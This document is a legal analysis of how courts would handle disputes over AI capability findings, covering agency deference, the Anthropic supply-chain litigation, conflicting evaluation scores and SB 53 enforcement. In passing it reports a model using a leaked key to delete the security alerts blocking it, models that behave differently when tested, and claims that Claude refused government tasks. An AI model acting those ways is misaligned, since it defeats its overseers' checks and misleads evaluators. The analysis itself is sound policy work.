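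A court can also reject a finding because the test does not suit the thing tested. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, reviewed the EPA's listing of an industrial chemical called MDI as a high-risk air pollutant. The EPA had estimated exposure with a general computer model that treated MDI as a gas, although it is solid at room temperature. The court set the listing aside because the computer model bore no rational relationship to how the chemical behaves. A developer could make the same argument if an agency rated its AI model dangerous based on multiple-choice questions about virology. The agency would need evidence linking the ability to answer those questions to the ability to help someone in a laboratory.

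It is not always easy to separate a statute's meaning from the facts. Suppose an agency and a developer agree that a model finished a simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Whether that makes the model "capable" depends on both what the word means and what the test showed. In *Bufkin v. Collins* (2025), a veterans' benefits case, the Supreme Court held that reviewing courts should defer on mixed questions of law and fact that are mostly factual. Developers will therefore argue that their disputes are about the statute's meaning, and agencies will argue that they are about test results.

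### Changing the test midway

An agency may not know what evidence it needs until it has seen some applications. Makers of flavoured vaping liquids accused the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) of exploiting this. The law required them to show that selling their products was "appropriate for the protection of the public health", and FDA guidance suggested that they probably would not need long-term studies. The FDA then rejected their applications, partly because the applications lacked randomised trials, studies following users over time or similarly strong evidence that the flavours helped smokers more than tobacco-flavoured liquids did. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court in New Orleans, said that the FDA had sent the companies on "a wild goose chase".

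The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025). Justice Samuel Alito wrote that an agency may change its position if it shows that it knows it is doing so, gives good reasons and takes account of people who relied on the old one. But the FDA had mostly not changed its position. It had never promised in its guidance that weaker evidence would be enough, and had left itself room to judge each application. The FDA had, however, called the companies' plans for keeping products away from children critical and then not looked at them. The Court sent back only that issue, for the lower court to reconsider whether the mistake affected the result.

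The decision would help an AI agency that had published cautious guidance. If the agency had said that a study of uplift among novices "may not be necessary", it could probably still refuse to approve a model for lack of one. Developers would be better protected by a written commitment, such as a rule that a model passes if it scores below a stated level at a stated token budget. An agency that abandoned such a rule without explanation would probably lose in court.

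### How much can Congress hand over?

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it claims power over matters of great economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to stop the EPA from relying on a little-used part of the Clean Air Act to shift electricity generation away from coal. The Biden administration based its AI reporting duty on the Defense Production Act of 1950, and using that law to license models as well would invite the same objection. Mark and Scher conclude that any requirement for government approval of AI models would need new legislation. The doctrine is much less of an obstacle once Congress has clearly given an agency the power to decide which models are dangerous.

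Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give away its power to make laws, so it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* reported speculation that the Supreme Court would soon make this test stricter. But the Court kept the test by six votes to three in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a case about a fund that subsidises phone and internet service. Congress had described universal service as "an evolving level" of service that the Federal Communications Commission must set periodically, and had listed the factors to consider. Kagan, now writing for the majority, found that guidance sufficient. A statute could likewise define dangerous capabilities as an evolving list with stated criteria.

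In *Consumers' Research*, the Court allowed the commission to rely on a private company to estimate how much money the fund needed, because the commission kept the final decision. An AI agency could probably use outside evaluators on the same terms, but it could not let an evaluator's score automatically determine a model's legal status.

An agency that wants to fine a company may have to prove its case to a jury. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined a hedge fund manager, George Jarkesy, $300,000 for fraud in a proceeding before its own in-house judge. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that he was entitled to a jury in federal court because the claim closely resembled an ordinary fraud suit. A federal AI agency would probably also need a jury trial to fine a company for lying about its model's abilities. A fine for releasing a model without required tests may not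 require a jury, because it looks less like a traditional lawsuit and a 1977 decision, which *Jarkesy* distinguished, let an agency impose penalties for unsafe workplaces. An order that only withholds approval would probably not require a jury either, since it imposes no fine.

A judge reviewing an agency's technical finding asks whether it was reasonable, but jurors do not defer to the agency. In a jury trial, the finding is one side's evidence, and the jurors can believe the company's experts instead.

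A court may accept an agency's interpretation of its own rules and still cancel a fine for breaking them. General Electric had cleaned old transformers containing PCBs, which are toxic chemicals, and recycled some of the solvent before burning the rest. The EPA fined it $25,000, interpreting its rules to require the company to burn everything immediately. In *General Electric Co. v. EPA* (1995), the D.C. Circuit accepted that interpretation but cancelled the fine because a company acting in good faith could not have identified the requirement with "ascertainable certainty". The EPA's own regional offices had disagreed about it. An AI agency that announced a new testing method in March could probably apply it to a model released in June, but would have trouble fining a company for not using it on a model released in January.

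### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Two federal courts recently reached opposite results when reviewing an official finding about an AI company. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Department of War use its Claude models for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 3 March Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk" under two statutes, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

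Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The statute covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as aimed at covert attacks, not open disagreement over contract terms. The government argued that predicting supply chain risk was within its special expertise, so her review had to be "most deferential", a phrase from *Baltimore Gas*. She answered that the finding failed even under "maximum deference", because officials had given no reason to suspect that Anthropic would secretly sabotage anything.

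The technical basis of the designation was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the official who was also negotiating the contract. It warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and the government did not contest this. It shifted to arguing that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update, although the department tests each new model before using it. Lin also found that:

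- the department's regulations called for a risk assessment by its intelligence under secretary, not by Michael
- officials had stated that no less intrusive measure was available, without discussing any
- they had prepared the justification after Hegseth announced the result.

Lin concluded that the designation was arbitrary. She compared it with *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed it was contrived.

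Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The statute in that case covers a risk from "any person", not only an adversary, and adds the words "otherwise manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found ample support for the department's conclusion. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. A dispute over a military operation had also left officials unsure whether Claude would perform as they needed.

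CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, quotes the majority as giving "more deference" to assessments of national security. But the majority interpreted the statute itself without deferring, and concluded that "manipulate" requires no bad motive, so Anthropic's reasons for its conduct did not matter. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, used the same methods of interpretation and decided that the law covers only deliberate subversion by deceptive means. Their disagreement did not depend on a dispute about how Claude works. If one of the two judges in the majority had read "manipulate" as Henderson did, Anthropic would have won.

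The courts also disagreed about process. Lin held that Anthropic should have received notice and a chance to reply before the designation, because officials had shown no urgency. She relied on *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, an August 2026 decision in which the D.C. Circuit required this for a Chinese company that the Pentagon had publicly listed as a "Chinese military company". She also said Anthropic could easily have corrected the misunderstanding about its access to Claude. The statute in Anthropic's D.C. Circuit case also normally requires advance notice, but lets officials delay it for an urgent national security reason. The majority held that prompt notice of the exclusion and its reasons, with a fair opportunity to contest it afterwards, was enough.

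Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court will probably agree to rehear it, since it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Whatever the full court decides, both cases are about whether the military could trust a supplier. An agency that banned a model from the whole market because of its capabilities would have less claim to the deference courts give military purchasing, and would need better evidence than a four-page memorandum.

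### One order under three statutes

Suppose a federal department tests an unreleased model with a budget of 50 million tokens per attempt, and the model completes a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. The developer's own tests, with 2.5 million tokens, produced 2 successes in 10. The department declares the model dangerous and forbids its release, and the developer sues. The table shows how the case would differ under three versions of the law.

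| Version | Wording | Who decides what "dangerous" means | What a court can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | "No developer may release a dangerous AI model" | The court | The meaning, afresh; the test results, for reasonableness |
| Delegating | Adds "as the department defines that term by rule", with factors to consider | The department, within those factors | Whether the department followed the factors and procedures and explained itself |
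| Barring review | Adds that no court may review the department's decision | The department | Mainly constitutional claims |

Under the silent version, the developer might concede every test result and still win. It would argue that "dangerous" means likely to cause harm in actual use, so safeguards such as refusals and monitoring count in its favour. The department would answer that the word covers what the model could do if someone removed those safeguards. Both readings are plausible, so the judge would have to choose between them. If the developer's reading prevailed, more testing would not help the department, because it would have measured the wrong thing.

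Under the delegating version, the argument would be about the department's rule. If the rule already set the token budget at 50 million and the pass mark at 5 in 10, the developer's results with a smaller budget would hardly matter. The department would still have to explain why it chose those numbers and why results from a small simulated network are evidence about real ones. If it explained both, *Baltimore Gas* suggests it would win. Its case would be much weaker if it had skipped the rule and chosen the budget after seeing the model's scores. Even then, a court would normally return the decision to the department, which could reach the same result with better reasons.

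Under the version that bars review, the order would probably stand even if the test was badly designed. But courts read such bars narrowly. The statute in Lin's case has one, quoted by Lawfare, that applies when the government limits disclosure of its decision, but the government had filed its whole record publicly. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims although the law left dismissals to the agency's director. The developer could therefore bring constitutional claims that it had no notice or that officials were punishing its speech. It could also argue that the department had acted entirely outside its powers, but in 2025 the Supreme Court called that kind of claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass".

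Barring judicial review would protect the order better than any later punishment. If the developer released the model anyway and the government prosecuted, *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987) would matter because the Supreme Court held there that the government cannot use an administrative decision as an element of a crime if the defendant never had a meaningful chance to have a court review it. Export control statutes also restrict review of some designations, but the Anthropic litigation suggests a less drastic way to avoid delay. The law that the D.C. Circuit applied sends challenges straight to that court and gives companies 60 days to file. Anthropic had a final ruling from the three judges in less than seven months. Although that is quick for a lawsuit, it is a long time to delay a model release.

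## How is a capability proved when test results conflict?

A jury trial about a dangerous model may depend on whose tests the jurors believe. Suppose a law forbids releasing without a licence any model that can solve more than half of the 50 hacking exercises in a named suite. A developer's model solves 27 (54%). The developer decides that this is too close to the limit to prove anything and releases the model. A federal agency then runs the same suite with better tools, and the model solves 34 (68%). The government sues for a civil penalty and considers prosecuting.

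### Why competent testers disagree

Better tools alone could explain a gap between two test results for the same model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, in a standardised agent scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for its own models. If the legal limit had been 50%, the choice of scaffold would have determined whether the model exceeded it. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing one scaffold setting cut the number of tasks GPT-4o solved from 10 to 6 out of 15.

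Developers usually test a model in the scaffold they trained it on. *DCAS* (2026) found that every fine-tuned model in its study did worse in at least one other scaffold. An agency without the developer's scaffold may therefore underestimate a model, and a developer that wants a low score can pick an unfamiliar scaffold. The problem may persist as models improve. Starace's *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared five models in three scaffolds. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but on the harder questions, the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from the more structured scaffolds.

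Time and token budgets matter in the same way, as AISI's cyber tests showed, and so does the tester's persistence. When the security laboratory Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, it allowed up to 1,000 turns per challenge and restarted the model whenever it gave up or asked for a hint. A tester who counted a challenge as failed the first time the model gave up would have reported a lower score.

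OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which describes those tests, also shows how much results depend on the scoring rule. In OpenAI's own cyber range, the model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. Under that rule, a model with a 1 in 16 chance of success on each attempt would pass about 64% of the time. The rule makes sense for assessing the threat from a patient attacker, but it measures reliability poorly, so OpenAI used single attempts for another set of tasks.

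Testers also have to decide how to count tasks they did not run. OpenAI's results for an older model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, list seven passes, four failures and four scenarios with no result. OpenAI reported a score of 47%, which is seven out of 15, but counting only the 11 scenarios with results would give 64%. Irregular's tests ranked the two models differently from OpenAI's. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 86%, 72% and 53% on Irregular's three suites, and the older model scored 100%, 80% and 53%, although Irregular ran it in a different scaffold. GPT-5.3-Codex also failed every challenge on a fourth Irregular benchmark.

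The same work can get different scores under different grading rules. *SkillForgeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents follow detailed specifications, gave Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 85.7% under loose grading and 40.9% when the model had to meet every requirement of a task. Scores also depend on how refusals are counted. OpenAI counts a refusal as a success when it decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because a model that declines to answer may still be able to. That caution is sensible for a company, but a court needs proof that the model has the capability. If 6 of the agency's 34 successes were refusals, the agency would have demonstrated only 28, a success rate of 56%.

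A flawed test can also inflate a score. In one OpenAI scenario, the model found a key in a log that should not have exposed it, then used the key to delete the security alerts that were blocking it. After OpenAI fixed the flaw, the model failed the scenario. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer could disagree about whether the first attempt was a real hack or the result of a broken test. A more common problem is that a model may have read published solutions during training. Models may also perform differently when they detect a test.

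### What the two scores prove

The wording of the law determines how much statistics matters. If it covers any model that "scores more than 50%" on the suite, the developer's own result of 27 out of 50 is over the limit and nearly settles the case. If it covers a model that "can solve more than 50% of tasks of this kind", the 50 tasks are only a sample, and the court has to decide whether the model's true success rate on all such tasks is above 50%.

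A 95% confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved a score, using a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. The developer's interval runs from about 40% to 67%, so the true rate could be on either side of the limit. The agency's interval runs from about 54% to 79%, entirely above the limit.

The records for each task would be better evidence of whether the tests disagree than the overlap between the two intervals, which the developer might cite to argue that they don't. Suppose the agency's run solved all 27 tasks that the developer's run solved, and 7 more. If the two setups were equally good, a split that lopsided in either direction would happen only about 1.6% of the time. But if, with the same totals, the agency's run solved 12 tasks that the developer's missed and missed 5 that the developer's solved, a gap at least that large would arise by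 chance about 14% of the time. A judge should therefore order both sides to hand over their full logs as well as their totals.

To calculate the probability that the model is over the limit, which an interval does not give, an expert has to start with an assumption about the true rate, called a prior, and update it with the results. With a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the developer's 27 out of 50 gives about a 71% chance that the true rate exceeds 50%. That may be enough for a civil penalty, but it falls far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt, which courts refuse to quantify.

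The developer's expert could choose another prior. Suppose the company's previous model solved about 40% of similar tasks, and the expert gives that history the weight of 20 tasks, 8 solved and 12 failed. Adding the new results makes 35 solved and 35 failed, so the probability falls to 50%. The government would then lose even a civil case if it had no other evidence. An expert could offer either prior in good faith, and the jury would have to decide whether the older model was a fair guide to the new one.

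The larger risk is that the calculation leaves something out. Suppose the solutions to 5 of the 50 tasks were online before training, and the model solved all 5 in both tests. The table shows the results with and without those tasks, using the uniform prior.

| Test | Solved | 95% interval | Chance that the true rate exceeds 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, all tasks | 27 of 50 (54%) | 40–67% | 71% |
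| Agency, all tasks | 34 of 50 (68%) | 54–79% | Over 99% |
| Developer, leaked tasks removed | 22 of 45 (49%) | 35–63% | 44% |
| Agency, leaked tasks removed | 29 of 45 (64%) | 50–77% | 97% |

Removing five tasks reverses the developer's result, and the original interval did not reflect this. The interval also treats the scaffold, token budget and grading as fixed, and assumes that the tasks are a fair sample of the danger. Results can change even when a test is repeated with the same settings. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports that one model solved 11 of 15 tasks at first and 13 when rerun. The developer's model is only two tasks above the limit.

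When two competent tests conflict, the higher score is usually better evidence of capability, because a low score may reflect weak elicitation. The developer's best reply is that the agency's tools produced the result. If those tools include ready-made attack programs, the model may have needed only to choose one. The agency could test this by running a weaker model with the same tools. If the weaker model solved 10 tasks, most of the agency's result would be due to the disputed model, but if it solved 30, the developer would have a strong defence.

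### When the evidence is a trial with people

Some laws and bills depend on how much a model helps a person, so one side may offer an uplift study. One of the most rigorous is Hong, Kleinman and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet and leading AI models (77 people) or the internet without AI (76 people). Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on laboratory tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. The models lacked the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the people judging success did not know who had used AI.

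Only 4 people in the AI group (5.2%) and 5 in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, and the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, but the 95% interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data were compatible with a model that cut success by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and tended to get further through each one. After the trial, the researchers pooled the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the chance of any improvement at about 85%.

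That estimate might persuade a civil jury if the law covered a model that gives novices "any" help, but a law that required "substantial" help would be much harder to enforce with this study. If the estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the published interval implies only about a 13% chance that AI at least doubled the success rate. American courts have considered whether a risk doubled in suits over drugs and chemicals. In 1995, after the Supreme Court sent back the *Daubert* case, the Ninth Circuit required evidence that a morning-sickness drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects, because with a smaller increase, most of the affected children would have been harmed anyway.

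A developer could not use the trial to prove that its model was harmless either. So few people finished that a trial of this size would probably have missed a real doubling, from 6.6% to about 13%. The trial also tested mid-2025 models with people working alone for eight weeks, so it is weak evidence about a model released in late 2026 or a group with a trained biologist.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a computer-based study published the same month, reached a different result. Access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4, and a good cross-examiner would point this out to the jury. The two studies are compatible because answering a question about an experiment is easier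 than carrying it out. A law about making a weapon calls for laboratory evidence, while a law about giving expert-level advice could rely on computer-based evidence.

### Access to the model and the tests

Before trial, each side will want to examine what the other used in its tests. The best guide to this kind of dispute is the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Chun* (2008). Twenty people charged with drunk driving challenged the Alcotest, a machine that estimates blood alcohol from breath. Its manufacturer, Draeger, at first refused to let their experts see the source code. The special master, a retired judge the court had appointed to hear the evidence, had to rely on "black box" testing, in which technicians give the machine samples of known alcohol concentration and check its readings.

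The court saw merit in that method, since a machine that always gives the right answer may not need explaining. But because the defendants' rights were at stake, the court allowed a review of the code once Draeger joined the case. Its 2007 order in *State v. Chun* sent the code to an independent software firm, which the special master would choose if the parties could not agree. The defendants had to pay for the review, and the firm had 90 days to report.

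The reviewers found few real errors, but one could make the software report the wrong final result when the first two breath samples disagreed and the police took a third. The court upheld the machine in general but ordered the state to recalculate those results and tightened the limit on how far two readings could differ. It also required the state to give every defendant 12 documents about the machine and its maintenance, and to print the software version on each report.

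In a capability case, the developer would need to keep its model and scaffold secret, and the agency would need to protect its questions, which lose their value if they leak. The arrangement in *Chun* could work for both, with a neutral laboratory running the agency's tasks on the exact version that the developer released. Federal judges can order the parties to protect trade secrets, for example by letting only outside experts see them. A company has no privilege against self-incrimination, so a grand jury could demand its test records. A contract can be a bigger obstacle. According to Seton Hall Law's *The Untestable Drunk Driving Test*, New Jersey had agreed not to reverse-engineer the Alcotest. An agency that licensed a private benchmark on such terms might be unable to defend its own evidence.

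Before and after each suspect's breath samples, the breath machine measures a vapour with a known alcohol concentration of 0.10 and stops if its reading falls outside 0.095 to 0.105. AI evaluations can't be checked this way because nobody has a model whose true capability is known. The closest substitute is to run an older, well-studied model in each session and discard the session if that model's score has moved too far from its earlier results.

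New Jersey's breath-test machine also reports the lowest of four readings and drops the third decimal place, so 0.089 becomes 0.08, which gives the driver the benefit of the doubt. A court could do the same with repeated runs of one AI test setup. But it should not take the lowest score from several different setups, since that would favor the tester who made the least effort.

Skipping a calibration step can undo many cases. A New Jersey police sergeant failed to use the approved thermometer when he calibrated some Alcotest breath-testing machines. The New Jersey Supreme Court later ruled on the results, and a law firm reported the ruling under the title *Over 20,000 DWI Charges Undermined by Alcotest, NJ Supreme Court Rules*. An agency that used one faulty scaffold to test every model would face the same problem with fewer but much larger cases.

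Classified tests are harder to share. In a criminal trial, the Classified Information Procedures Act lets a judge replace secret material with a summary if the defendant can still mount substantially the same defence. A summary might give the topic of each question and the score. That would not help a developer who argues that the grader marked wrong answers as right, so the developer would need an expert with a security clearance. If the government refused to disclose material that the defence needed, the judge could dismiss the charge. A developer challenging an agency order would have weaker rights. The D.C. Circuit held in *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014) that a company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence behind an order against it, but not the classified evidence.

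### Getting the tests before a jury

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert testimony in federal court. The expert must be qualified, and the testimony must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts, come from reliable methods and apply those methods reliably to the case. A 2023 amendment made explicit that the side offering the expert must show that these requirements are more likely than not met. That standard applies even in criminal cases, because it determines only what the jury may hear.

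In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested factors for judging whether a method is reliable. They fit a capability test unevenly:

- Can others test the method? Yes, if the tester kept the model version, scaffold, prompts and logs.
- Have other experts reviewed it? Often not, because publishing the tasks would spoil them. Review by outside experts under a confidentiality agreement is a partial substitute.
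- What is its error rate? Repeated runs show how much scores vary by chance, but nobody knows how often testers miss an ability that a model has.
- Do standards govern how testers carry it out? Few do, as OpenAI's different pass rules show.
- Do specialists generally accept it? They accept capture-the-flag exercises as a measure of hacking skill, but not as a measure of real-world harm.

The last distinction could lead a court to exclude some testimony. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed judges to reject an expert's opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide. The agency's expert could safely testify that the model solved 34 tasks. The expert would need much more support to claim that the model could therefore shut down a power company, and the government would have to make that claim under the sample clause about "serious harm".

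Both tests in the example would probably reach the jury. *Daubert* left "shaky but admissible evidence" to cross-examination, and neither side's method is plainly unsound. The result might differ in state court, where attorneys general would normally enforce the new frontier laws. Courts in California, New York and Illinois still ask whether scientists generally accept a new technique, as New Jersey's did in *Chun*. That standard does not require unanimity, but it could be a real obstacle for a scaffold that an agency built last month.

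Another rule might one day cover machine-generated scores. Many evaluators use one AI model to grade another. If a human expert relies on those grades, Rule 702 already requires the expert to show that the grader is reliable. Lawrence Solum's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), which describes the work of law professor Jeffrey Bellin, reports a gap when the witness is not an expert. For example, a technician might print the grades and read them out. Proposed Rule 707 would have applied Rule 702's reliability requirements to such evidence.

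The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules did not recommend proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 in May 2026. According to Judge Jesse Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), many people thought the original phrase "machine-generated" was too broad. The committee wrote a narrower draft that covers only artificial intelligence and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system works. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that any version is more than three years away, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

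Even the new draft would probably not cover the tested model's own answers. If a model writes a working attack program, the government offers the program as an object, as it would a seized drug, and an expert explains what it does. An AI grader's verdict is different because it is an opinion.

In a prosecution, the developer could also insist on questioning the people who ran the agency's test. *Chun* held that a breath machine's printout is not testimony, but an evaluation report contains many human judgements. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court limited prosecutors' ability to present an absent laboratory analyst's findings through a substitute expert. The agency should therefore expect its engineers to testify.

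### From two scores to one verdict

Courts already decide cases in which several imperfect tests give scores near a legal limit. The Constitution forbids executing a person with an intellectual disability, and Alabama's definition of the condition includes an IQ of 70 or below. Joseph Smith, whom an Alabama court sentenced to death for murder, scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74 on five IQ tests. All the scores were above 70, but the margin of error on the 72 extended down to 69. The state courts rejected his claim of disability. In 2021 a federal judge reviewing the sentence called it a close case, considered evidence of how Smith functioned in daily life, and found that he had proved his disability.

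In *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to decide how judges should combine multiple IQ scores, but dismissed the case without answering the question. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who agreed with the dismissal, wrote that no single formula exists and that judges should weigh all the evidence. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, wanted them to use a recognised method, such as a composite score or the median. The median of Smith's scores was 74.

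Alito's methods suit repeated measurements of the same thing. The two scores in the AI case average 61%, but that figure does not describe the model's performance with either set of tools. His point about higher scores transfers better to AI. He cited psychologists who think a person's higher scores are usually more accurate, because tiredness, anxiety and lack of effort all lower scores. Poor elicitation also lowers a model's scores. Leaked answers and loose grading raise them, so a judge would have to rule those out before preferring the higher result.

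A court could also apply Sotomayor's approach to AI by looking beyond the tests. Records of what customers did with the model could matter more than either score. An older ruling, *Hall v. Florida* (2014), barred states from treating an IQ score as final without considering its margin of error. It would not bind a court in an AI case because it concerned the death penalty, but its reasoning would still help a developer whose model scored just over the limit, unless the law expressly made the score itself the trigger.

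If the experts still disagree widely, a federal judge can appoint another under Rule 706. Both sides may question that expert, and the judge may tell the jury that the court made the appointment. Judges seldom use this power, but in the 1990s one appointed a panel of scientists to assess thousands of claims that silicone breast implants caused disease. In 1998 the panel found no convincing evidence of a link. In a capability case, the appointed expert could run a third test under conditions both sides had accepted beforehand. The main difficulty would be finding a qualified expert who had not worked for a leading developer or the agency.

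The government should win the civil case if the agency's test withstands challenge, because the agency's result is clearly above 50% and the developer's own result is slightly above 50%. The developer would have to show that the agency's tools, rather than the model, solved the tasks, or that leaked answers explain the scores. Even without the five leaked tasks, the agency's result gives a 97% chance that the model is over the limit.

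The prosecution would be much harder, even though the jury might accept the agency's score beyond reasonable doubt. As in the export case against Wu, the jury would have to decide for itself whether the model met the definition when the developer released it. If the law also required knowledge, the agency's score would not prove it, because the developer did not have that score at the time and knew only that its model had solved 27 of 50 tasks. To convict, prosecutors would probably need more evidence, such as messages in which the developer's engineers admitted stopping the tests early because they expected a higher score.

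## What happens when a company's own thresholds become binding?

In a prosecution, a developer's internal documents would be evidence of what it knew. California's SB 53 goes further by requiring a large developer to comply with a safety framework that it writes and publishes, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If the company and the state disagree about what the framework requires, a judge has to interpret the company's own text.

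### How a promise becomes a duty

SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how the company defines and tests for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies when a model reaches a threshold, and how it manages the risk that a model it uses internally will get around human oversight. The Act lets each company set its own thresholds. One developer could promise to stop work at a stated level and another to "consider appropriate measures", and both frameworks would probably comply. New York and Illinois have adopted much the same design.

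A company can rewrite its framework, but it must publish any material change within 30 days and explain it. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following the framework. The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith does not cover breaches of the framework itself, so a company that breaks its framework through an honest mistake can still owe a penalty. The amount depends on how serious the violation was.

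The law firm Jenner & Block, in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, expected Attorney General Rob Bonta to actively enforce the state's AI laws. The first public allegation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two danger levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It can do so by carrying out a whole attack on a "reasonably hardened" target by itself, or by finding flaws that matter in real attacks and exploiting them without human help. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity.

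OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High as a precaution. It had not found that the model met the definition, but it could not rule the capability out. The model was the first to pass all three groups of tests for which OpenAI had set pass marks, which covered professional hacking challenges, flaws in web applications, and OpenAI's cyber range. OpenAI regarded passing all three as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating.

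The framework links a High rating to several protections, including safeguards against misalignment when the company uses a model internally on a large scale. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developer, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards.

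OpenAI had anticipated the objection in the model's system card, the safety report it published with the release. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and accepted that readers could think a High cyber rating was enough to require the safeguards. OpenAI had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, and told Nolan it was confident it had complied with the law.

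OpenAI's position therefore depended on long-range autonomy, for which it had no robust test. It relied instead on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks, and on its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. The system card also contains some evidence against OpenAI's position. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that GPT-5.3-Codex kept making progress on hard cyber tasks after 50 million tokens or more and tens of hours of analysis. This is weaker evidence of autonomy than it sounds, because the center's own specialists were using the model to look for bugs.

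If the safeguards had been required, OpenAI would have had little defence on the facts. It had been monitoring its coding models' internal use for five months, but it reviewed that use only after it happened. OpenAI acknowledged that such monitoring does not prevent harm in the way a formal report on internal safeguards would require.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the framework was clear. He said OpenAI should have either admitted that it had not followed its plan or changed the plan before the release. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

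### How would a judge read an ambiguous framework?

Courts have no settled method for interpreting a document like this, so a judge would probably borrow one, perhaps from contract law. Under the California Civil Code, courts interpret lasting uncertainty in a contract against the party that caused it. A safety framework is not a contract, but the same reasoning applies because OpenAI chose the words and could have added the condition about autonomy at any time. OpenAI also could not claim the deference that courts sometimes give an agency's reading of its own regulations, because that deference depends on the authority Congress gives to agencies.

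Privacy policies are a closer parallel. Companies write these themselves, and since the late 1990s the Federal Trade Commission has treated breaking one as a deceptive practice. Under the commission's 1983 policy on deception, if reasonable consumers could read a statement two ways and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. A judge who read SB 53's ban on misleading statements the same way would give weight to OpenAI's admission about the impression its wording could create. The good-faith exemption might still protect the company from that charge, but not from a charge of failing to follow the framework.

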